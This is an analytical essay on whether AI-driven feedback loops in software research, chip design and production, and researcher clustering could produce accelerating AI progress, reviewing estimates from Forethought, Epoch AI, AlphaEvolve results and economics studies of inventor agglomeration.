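All these figures leave out the loop in which better algorithms let models run on less computing power, so the same chips can supply more AI researchers. In an extended version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds a second term to the gain, which could raise it above the threshold for a speed-up that would otherwise fade. They think the effect is weak for now, because agents in METR's speedrun experiments stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

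### Estimates for full automation

Most earlier work covers the case where AI does all the research. If labour is the only input and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency. The second and third factors therefore multiply to one, and the gain equals the returns to research.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts this gain at 1.2. It starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and makes five adjustments:

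| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve finished models | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold of one, and several are close to guesses. Forethought therefore uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58 percent of the probability above one, hence the published odds of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate after full automation. Lowering both ends of the range by a third would reduce the odds to about 40 percent.

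Even an accelerating loop might not accelerate for long. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits, and assumes the gain declines along the way. With its median values, the gain falls from 1.2 to 1 after roughly a 70-fold improvement.

Forethought's simulations give a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years do. Much of the 57 percent comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress under full automation, to a median of eight times the earlier pace. If software normally supplies half of AI progress, an eightfold pace gives four years of progress in one, even when the gain is exactly 1.

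Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of returns, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if returns stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. In their calculation, which starts from the current pace of one doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.

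Their timing depends on λ as well as on the returns. Their values average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is odd for a parameter that is supposed to account for duplicated work. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the 17 months become 23. If λ is set to 0.3, Forethought's central value for the corresponding exponent, they become about six years.

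### One data point per field

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains how little data there is for these estimates. Its best evidence comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much it improves play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent computing time and used the number of tests to measure research effort. It estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above one.

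For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate over several years, so each estimate in effect used a single data point. All four medians exceeded one, but not by a statistically significant amount. Epoch AI gave more weight to Stockfish because its data were much better, although a chess engine is very different from a language model.

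The newer estimates still have wide 90 percent intervals: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. They measure research effort by the number of people who publish in a field, but fields also use ideas from people outside them. If the number of people publishing in a field grew by 50 percent a year while the number whose ideas contributed to it grew by only 25 percent, the true returns would be 1.8 times the estimate. Counting too many people in a fast-growing field would cause the opposite error.

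Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested Jones's model on inputs growing by a few percent a year, whereas full automation could multiply them many times over. Taken literally, the model implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress instantly, even though some research steps have to happen in sequence no matter how many researchers there are.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

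Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could produce about 10^13 tokens a day. If AI matched experts at today's running costs, and a day of research took 500,000 tokens, that would equal the output of 20 million researchers. But these AI researchers would share a fixed supply of chips for experiments, and whether so many could work productively depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute (ε).

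Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight. If ε is below one, even unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(ε/(1−ε)):

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought uses the 0.83 case, in which unlimited AI researchers speed up software progress about 30-fold. A compute bottleneck can therefore rule out an endless explosion but still allow a large speed-up.

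Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of compute.

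They then replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of the laboratory's biggest models, because testing an idea for a large model may require an experiment nearly as large. The elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

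The two results conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, since models grew faster than compute prices fell. Laboratories bought so much more compute that its share of spending rose, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But they also devoted a larger share of spending to experiments despite the higher price, as one would expect if they could not do without them.

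We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split at OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

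The historical record is some evidence against a hard bottleneck, because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either stopping progress. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple version of the bottleneck, but weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, because their number may have changed much less.

Small experiments could also stand in for large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also catch bugs before an experiment starts, or stop it as soon as the result is clear. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck. It gives a one-time increase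 in the number of experiments, and further progress then needs either more compute or steadily better extrapolation methods.

Even an elasticity of exactly one, the intermediate case, could stop the loop. Labour's contribution then equals its share of research spending. If that share is a third, in line with one estimate of salaries' share of model training costs, returns of 1.2 to 1.9 shrink to 0.4 to 0.6. Forethought reduced its estimate by only a quarter to account for compute no longer growing, arguing that laboratories had made past progress without running more frontier-sized experiments. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about whether that argument is right.

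### Algorithms that need scale

Growing compute may also have contributed to past progress by making existing algorithms more valuable. Researchers had previously estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

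Researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. The separate effects, including that of the switch from the older LSTM design, multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous estimates for innovations the researchers hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

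The missing gains appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Correcting the balance between model size and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. The switch to transformers and the corrected balance account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help larger models more.

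The 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. But the pattern is a problem for every estimate of returns that treats algorithmic progress as separate from compute. If a laboratory trains the same design with more compute each year, the design's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, and a researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline records algorithmic progress every year. In one comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improved by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

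An AI research loop on fixed chips would lose that part of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for rates of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If a fixed stock of chips allowed only the lower rate, the gain in their calibration would fall from 0.56 to 0.21. Scale also affects discovery, because an algorithm that helps only in large models can look unremarkable in a small-scale test.

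Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to treat the lower rate as a forecast. Laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. With fixed compute, they would have a reason to look, as academic researchers already do, for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

### Spurts and narrow acceleration

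A gain above one can also be temporary, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In the earlier example, two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI improves only one of them. At first, making that step 1 percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once the step is nine times as efficient as it was at the start, another 1 percent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 percent. A gain that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 once that step is just 1.4 times as efficient as it was at the start.

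The speed-up can resume if AI learns to do the neglected step. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency gains, which let a chip do more AI research, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Where tasks depend on each other, the human tasks eventually limit the pace if only efficiency improves, so sustained acceleration also needs capability gains.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a model run faster. A new architecture is harder to judge because its value may show only after an expensive training run. This difference could also produce a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but improves much more slowly at other work. The loop requires only the skills that feed back into AI research, so the three-factor condition can be met without progress in medicine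 or management.

Data are one reason AI could improve faster in some fields than in others. A model can make many attempts at a programming or mathematics problem and learn from which ones succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, which would make this difference more important.

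Narrow progress might still spread to other fields. An AI that was good only at optimising algorithms could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Until progress spreads like this, the ECI is an awkward measure for the calibration. It combines many skills, so it could understate rapid improvement in the skills that drive the loop, or rise quickly because of skills that contribute nothing to AI research.

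## AI-designed chips and the combined effect of several loops

The calculations for AI research either hold the stock of chips fixed or treat its growth as an outside input. Two hardware loops would make the chip supply depend on AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work that improves each chip, and existing factories make the new designs. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the two because the first needs only thinking, so AI could take it over without any advance in robotics.

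### From a design to a working data centre

Google takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy a TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), its own AI chip, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Five generations of TPU for training models appeared between 2017 and 2025, one every two years on average.

Forethought roughly estimates that, once a chip is designed, bringing a new technique into an existing factory takes months, producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Faster design doesn't shorten any of these steps. If design took one year of a two-and-a-half-year cycle and AI reduced it to nothing, the cycle would still last a year and a half.

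Some of the later steps can also get shorter. Google could not use a third-generation TPU machine until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. Since the fourth generation, optical switches have let it use each group of 64 chips as soon as that group is ready. New designs also spread faster when the stock of AI compute is growing quickly. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old, so old chips don't have to wear out before newer ones make up most of it.

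Software has none of these physical steps, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first for other reasons too. AI laboratories can record their own researchers at work and train models on the recordings. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is held by specialists at other companies, who pass it on to apprentices. Testing an idea for making chips also often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

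Because of the delays, even a very strong chip loop would be slow. In Burtsev's model, an improvement grows by at most about 74 percent a year when R is 4 and the cycle takes two and a half years. That is slower than in the earlier example, where R was only 1.2 but the cycle took three months.

### What AlphaEvolve has contributed

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the most promising versions go into the next round. The method works only where a computer can score the answer, as it can for many problems in chip design and data-centre management.

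Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports three results that feed back into AI development:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025.
- A better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication made that operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.
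- A rewritten arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU does the same calculation with fewer bits. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the area, power or time it saves.

The difference between 23 percent and 1 percent is another case of Amdahl's law. A 23 percent speed-up removes about 19 percent of the time an operation takes, so this operation must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

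Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and said that one of its circuits was now part of the silicon. If this is the circuit from the 2025 announcement, the chip containing it was still "next-generation" a year later. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months, but Google DeepMind again gave no figure for the improvement in the chip.

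Other companies have started to use AlphaEvolve for hardware. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Substrate made its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster. The chipmaker Infineon described its first experiments as very positive but gave no numbers. Faster simulations let engineers try more designs, but the factory still takes as long to print the chosen design.

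### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, an older Google system, decides where to place the blocks of a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPU and in Axion, a general-purpose processor. It also reports that these layouts needed less wire than those of Google's design team.

Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could produce layouts as good as or better than human engineers' in under six hours. Researchers have argued about the evidence since. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, mostly did better. AlphaChip's developers replied that the team had skipped the pre-training on earlier chip designs, which the method relies on, and had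 used much less computing power.

Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, since a company is unlikely to risk its main AI chip on bad ones. But the wire-length comparison is with Google's own engineers, on designs outsiders can't examine, so it doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional software. If that software would have produced equally good layouts, AlphaChip adds nothing to the feedback loop, even if every TPU uses its layouts.

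### How far these gains are from closing the loop

The two savings with published sizes, 0.7 percent and 1 percent, are small next to the usual pace of progress. The world's stock of AI compute, at 3.3-fold growth a year, grows by 0.7 percent in about two days. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1 percent in a little over three days.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the feedback. Suppose AlphaEvolve finds savings of this size once a year, about 1.7 percent in total, and would find twice as much if effective compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) doubled. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so AlphaEvolve accounts for about 0.7 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which makes the feedback about 0.007. It would have to be roughly a hundred times as strong to overcome the drag of 0.7 in the fading example from the first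 section.

The true figure for all of Google's AI tools is surely higher, because this one omits the chip circuits, unpublished results and everything AI does outside AlphaEvolve. Including the circuits may not raise it much, though. Jouppi and colleagues report that TPU performance per watt rose about 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, which is about 53 percent a year. A circuit that cut a whole chip's power use by 5 percent would equal about six weeks of that progress.

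Google could measure the missing contribution without manufacturing anything. The old and new circuits do the same calculation, so engineers could run both through the same design software and compare their estimated area, speed and power. Repeating this for each generation would show whether better models find larger savings, which nobody has measured.

### Loops that strengthen each other

A weak chip loop could still matter, because better chips speed up software research and better software can speed up chip research. Two loops that would each fade alone may accelerate together. The 0.56 estimate for AI research covers only one sector. Cunningham and colleagues list modeling software, hardware and data as separate sectors among the open questions.

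*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which growth in a network of research fields accelerates by itself. It uses a matrix, a grid that records how strongly each field helps itself and every other field, after allowing for rising difficulty. The condition is met if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above one. This number is the factor by which improvements across the network grow in each round, once the proportions between the fields have settled.

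Suppose software and chips each have a gain of 0.7 alone, and each adds 0.4 to the other:

| | Help from software | Help from chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If both fields improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own improvement and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. Both grow by the same factor and stay in proportion, so 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue, and the pair accelerates. The result is less obvious if the first improvement is in software alone:

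| Round | Software | Chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

The total grows by 10 percent every round, but the improvement from software shrinks by 35 percent in two rounds and doesn't regain its original size until the eighth. Someone who measured only software might conclude that the loop was fading.

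Two loops that would each fade alone accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which their individual gains fall short of one. Here the product of the cross-effects is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair accelerates. Because the cross-effects are multiplied, each loop has to strengthen the other. If better chips helped software but better software did nothing for chips, the combined gain would stay at 0.7.

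Cycle times affect how fast improvements grow, but not the threshold. In the example, improvements would grow by 46 percent a year if every round took three months. If chip improvements took two and a half years and software improvements still took three months, growth would eventually be only about 8 percent a year. Neither loop can sustain itself alone, so the acceleration depends on effects that pass through the slower chip loop.

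Davidson and colleagues also include the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. Google would release only two or three generations of chips in that time. Ord proved that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date if there is a minimum time for each cycle. The simulation therefore suggests that small amounts of automation outside software can matter, but it is less useful for predicting when a takeoff would happen.

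The matrix entries might also shrink as AI researchers multiply, because research can be split into only so many parallel tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models ignore this limit, but still concludes that automating research would probably produce an explosion.

### The odds for each loop

Forethought has estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, assuming that AI already does all the work in the loop and that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't slow it down.

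| Loop | Odds alone | Main delay | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 50% | Training a model, about 3 months | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | about 65% | Adapting factories and printing chips, many months | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | about 80% | Building factories, years | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The software odds are close to even because the central estimate of returns to software research, 1.2, is close to the threshold of one. For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical record in which each doubling of all research inputs produced five doublings of performance. It assumes that 60 percent of those inputs were human thinking, which reduces the figure to 3. It then doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and cuts it to 4 because the easiest ideas come first. It lowers the estimate again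 because many experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching their physical limits, but still expects the result to be comfortably above one.

Taking 60 percent of the returns assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratory equipment. It may not, just as it may not make up for a shortage of experimental compute in software research. We can't settle this from the historical record, because the industry increased its spending on people and equipment together.

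The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives a gain of one. Better robot technology raises the gain and scarce materials lower it, though Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. The 80 percent figure depends on which of these two small effects is larger. If a tenth of the inputs, weighted by importance, were things robots couldn't make more of, such as land, doubling the rest would multiply output by only 1.87, and the gain would be 0.9.

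Forethought combines the loops by adding their gains. This agrees with the matrix method when each loop helps the other as much as it helps itself. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, since doubling a chip's speed and halving the computing a model needs both allow twice as many AI researchers to run. If all four entries in the example were 0.7, the combined gain would be 1.4, which equals the sum. With cross-effects of 0.4, the combined gain is only 1.1, so adding overstates it. By the addition rule, a software gain of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from hardware to reach the threshold of 1. Google's published results suggest that AI's current contribution to chip design is far below that.

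Forethought estimates about a 75 percent chance of acceleration from the software and chip technology loops combined, and about 90 percent from all three loops combined. If the loops' individual chances were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would already be 83 percent for the two loops and 97 percent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the same problem could weaken several loops at once. Both hardware loops would weaken if more compute stopped making models more intelligent, and all three would weaken if more intelligence stopped helping research.

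The loop most likely to sustain itself is also the slowest and probably the last that AI will automate. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, rapid software progress fades after about a thousandfold improvement. The hardware loops start some time later, slowly at first, and then become extremely fast. A forecaster who watched only software would see the first acceleration end and could wrongly conclude that a takeoff was no longer possible.

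## The concentration of researchers in a few laboratories and cities

People still direct the research on both software and chips, and most of them work near others in their field. Economists call this tendency to gather agglomeration. A cluster here means everyone who patents in one field in one city. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, reports that the ten largest clusters in computer science include 69 percent of US inventors in that field, and the ten largest in semiconductors include 77 percent. Agglomeration forms a feedback loop if researchers get more done near other researchers and their higher productivity then draws in more of them.

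In 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall gave one reason why people in the same trade gather in one place, which is that a new idea soon reaches others, who add ideas of their own. In a large cluster, a specialist in a narrow part of model training is also more likely to find a team that needs that skill. The AI companies with the most chips can test ideas that other employers can't afford to. They can also pay researchers more, since even a small improvement is worth a lot to a company with billions in revenue.

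Rich laboratories would attract researchers with compute and pay even if those researchers learned nothing from their colleagues. The concentration of good researchers in one place is therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop, which requires that researchers become more productive by working near each other.

### Moretti's estimate and Wiebe's corrections

Moretti used the patents of 109,846 US inventors to test whether a larger cluster raises output. Among the most prolific tenth of inventors, the elasticity of patenting with respect to cluster size was 0.0676, so doubling a cluster's size was associated with about 4.8 percent more patents per inventor. The estimate controls for lasting differences between inventors, firms, cities and fields.

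That is still a correlation. Promising inventors might move to big clusters just before their best years, or a local subsidy might raise both the number of inventors and their output. Moretti checked the first possibility by following inventors who moved between cities. To address the second, he predicted local growth from changes in the number of inventors in other cities, which should exclude purely local causes.

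Wiebe (2026), in a comment on Moretti's paper, found mistakes in both checks. The test on movers didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. In the other test, the data weren't sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figures from another's instead of comparing the same city over time. With the mistakes fixed, neither test shows a significant effect. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original, has accepted the comment. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises, "don't update too much on this paper".

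Clusters may still have an effect despite the corrected results, because the data misclassify some moves, which would hide part of a real effect. The correlation also varies more with cluster size than Moretti reported. Wiebe finds an elasticity of 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest, or 0.219 in the largest when clusters are ranked across all fields and years. Frontier AI researchers probably resemble prolific inventors in large clusters more than they resemble the average inventor. But citations per patent fall as clusters grow, so large firms may be filing some of the extra patents for use in legal disputes rather than to protect new ideas.

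Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, support a causal effect with a different method. They used differences in state income taxes, which lead some top inventors to move for reasons unrelated to research at their destination. They recorded 9,178 moves between 1977 and 2009. One additional top inventor arriving in a local area in a given year raised the patenting of inventors already there by about 6 percent. The rise was 4 percent among those who neither shared an employer with the newcomers nor had patented with them, so some of the knowledge spread between companies.

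Those percentages can't be converted into an elasticity for a place like Silicon Valley. The average area received 0.39 top inventors a year, while the area around Santa Clara received 22. If each arrival had raised patents by 6 percent, Santa Clara's patents would have more than tripled every year, which is not credible. The estimate is more informative about places where one arrival is a large change.

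### The missing link: how productivity attracts people

Let a be the elasticity of productivity with respect to cluster size, and b the percentage by which the cluster grows when its researchers become 1 percent more productive. The loop gain is ab, as with user data. Moretti's estimate of a is 0.0676, so the gain exceeds one only if b is above about 15.

None of these studies measures b. The nearest substitute is a measure of how pay affects where scientists locate. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, found that when a tax cut raises after-tax income in a state by 1 percent, the number of star scientists there rises by 0.4 percent a year until relative taxes change again. They estimate that New York's 2006 cut in its top rate, from 7.5 to 6.85 percent, brought in about three extra star scientists a year.

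Suppose that pay rises as fast as productivity, which is generous, since employers usually keep part of the benefit. Then b is 0.4 after one year and 4 after ten. Counting only the first round of feedback, the ten-year gain depends on a as follows:

| Elasticity of productivity (a) | Value of b needed for a gain of one | Gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0676 (Moretti's main estimate) | 14.8 | 0.27 |
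| 0.143 (largest clusters within each field and year) | 7.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.219 (largest clusters overall) | 4.6 | 0.88 |

Wiebe's corrected tests are consistent with a causal effect of zero, in which case there is no gain. Even the top row probably overstates the gain over a decade, because rents rise in a growing cluster and other cities respond with better offers.

For a single laboratory, b could be much larger, because researchers can change employers within San Francisco without moving house. Colleagues and prestige may also matter more to researchers than pay, which could explain why academic scientists in Moretti and Wilson's data didn't respond to personal taxes at all. A star hire might then attract others directly, and an estimate based on taxes would miss this effect. The effect is plausible for AI laboratories, but measuring it would require data on job offers and refusals.

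### Hiring at AI companies

The best evidence on the concentration of AI staff comes from career histories. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI jobs for other firms. The top tenth of the firms that hired any of these people took 56 percent of them in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. For other workers the share stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring.

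Li and colleagues also estimated how a firm's new hires depend on its past hires. The exponent they fitted works like the loop gain in the growth equation, except that it describes firms' shares of a given total. It was 1.046 for AI staff in the United States (confidence interval 1.033 to 1.058) and 0.965 for other staff. At an exponent of 1.046, a firm with ten times as many past AI hires as another gets about 11 times as many new ones.

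An exponent of 1.046 is above the threshold, but the divergence is slow. When the smaller of those two firms has doubled its past hires, the larger firm's lead has grown only from 10-fold to about 10.8-fold. The exponent is also not a causal estimate. A firm that pays well every year will have many past hires and many new ones, even if the past hires attract nobody.

The leading firms also change more often in AI hiring. Li and colleagues ranked US firms by how central they were in the network of job moves. On average, 73 percent of the top tenth in the ranking for AI staff stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent in the ranking for non-AI staff. Some of that turnover may be noise, since there are far fewer AI moves, but it suggests that an early lead in hiring is hard to keep.

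These data end in 2022, before the largest expansion at the frontier laboratories. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) says OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, about ten times as many as three years earlier.

Headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers, though. Sales and related work is the largest category of job openings at both companies, according to Epoch AI. Comparisons with Google are also unreliable, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside its AI division.

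Pay for the most senior researchers rose sharply in 2025. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The figure deserves some caution because Altman was describing a competitor's offers. But bids of anything like that size suggest that the supply of such researchers barely responds to pay in the short run, so higher offers mostly move them between employers.

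### One laboratory's gain and the field's gain

A laboratory that hires from a rival can raise its own output substantially while barely changing the field's total. Suppose two laboratories have 100 equally good researchers each, and one hires ten from the other. If Moretti's elasticity applies to laboratories, the hiring laboratory's output rises by 10.7 percent, the other's falls by 10.6 percent, and their combined output rises by less than 0.04 percent.

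Complete concentration would have a larger effect, but it could happen only once. Merging ten equal laboratories into one would raise output per researcher by 17 percent if the elasticity were 0.0676, or by 39 percent if it were 0.143. Wiebe calculated the effect of the opposite change, spreading US inventors evenly across the clusters in each field. If the correlations were causal, patents would fall by 32 percent, or by 12 percent when weighted by citations.

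The field gains more when a laboratory hires someone who would otherwise not have worked on AI, such as a physicist or a new graduate, than when it hires someone already in the field. Migration can have the same effect if it lets people do research they couldn't do at home. Li and colleagues count only moves between firms with headquarters in the same region, so their figures can't show how much migration from abroad contributes to the concentration.

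### When ideas pass between laboratories

The calculation with two laboratories ignores the knowledge that researchers take with them when they change employers. Burtsev shows why this knowledge could matter more than the change in headcount. His model links laboratories as the matrix linked software and chips, with a reproduction number for each laboratory and further numbers for how much its improvements help the others.

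In a hypothetical field of three laboratories, each improvement leads on average to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.2 at each of the other two. The reproduction number is 0.7 within each laboratory but 1.1 (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2) across the network, which puts the field above the threshold of 1 even though each laboratory alone is below it. If secrecy halves the transfers between laboratories, the network's number falls to 0.9 and improvements fade.

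Burtsev simulated three arrangements, using the same illustrative thresholds for AGI and ASI as in his single-laboratory model:

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research effort (reference = 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before an improvement feeds back | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| First AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
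| First ASI | 16.5 years | 12.6 years | 13.4 years |

In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts at the threshold and shares little. In the open case, all three laboratories start below the threshold but share a lot, and they reach ASI about four years sooner despite less effort and slower feedback. The simulation shows that sharing can outweigh effort, but Burtsev chose all these values to illustrate a mechanism, so it does not show that this happens in AI today. No one has published an estimate of how much one frontier laboratory's improvements speed up another's.

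Murata and Nakajima's 4 percent is evidence that some such transfers occur among inventors who live near each other. It also suggests that concentration in a city and concentration in a laboratory could have opposite effects on the field. Several rival laboratories in one city may leak ideas to each other through friends, meetings and job changes, whereas one dominant laboratory that publishes nothing leaves the rest of the field with less to build on.

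### What weakens the loop

Departures from leading laboratories tend to reduce concentration. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now a leading rival, in 2021. Such a departure weakens the original laboratory's feedback loop, but it can strengthen the field's if the new company tries ideas that its founders couldn't pursue before. Successful laboratories do have ways to keep researchers, however. Martin Cid Magazine points out that a stock-market listing would let Anthropic pay scarce researchers in publicly traded shares.

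Congestion probably slows the loop more. In Greenblatt's rule of thumb for AI research, the pace of progress scales with researchers' output to the power of 0.55 when compute is fixed. If adding staff has the same effect as raising each person's output, doubling a laboratory's staff without adding chips raises its pace by 46 percent. Moretti's cluster effect would increase that only to about 50 percent, so each researcher would still contribute about a quarter less than before. A laboratory can avoid this by buying chips as it hires, but its growth then also depends on the revenue loop. Wiebe found that among the less prolific 90 percent of inventors, those in larger clusters file slightly fewer patents, which may be another sign of congestion.

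Visa rules limit a cluster's ability to recruit from abroad. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, a common route for skilled foreign workers. The fee is small compared with a senior researcher's pay at a frontier laboratory, but large for a start-up or for anyone hiring a new graduate. It could therefore push foreign researchers towards the richest laboratories and reduce the number who come to the US.

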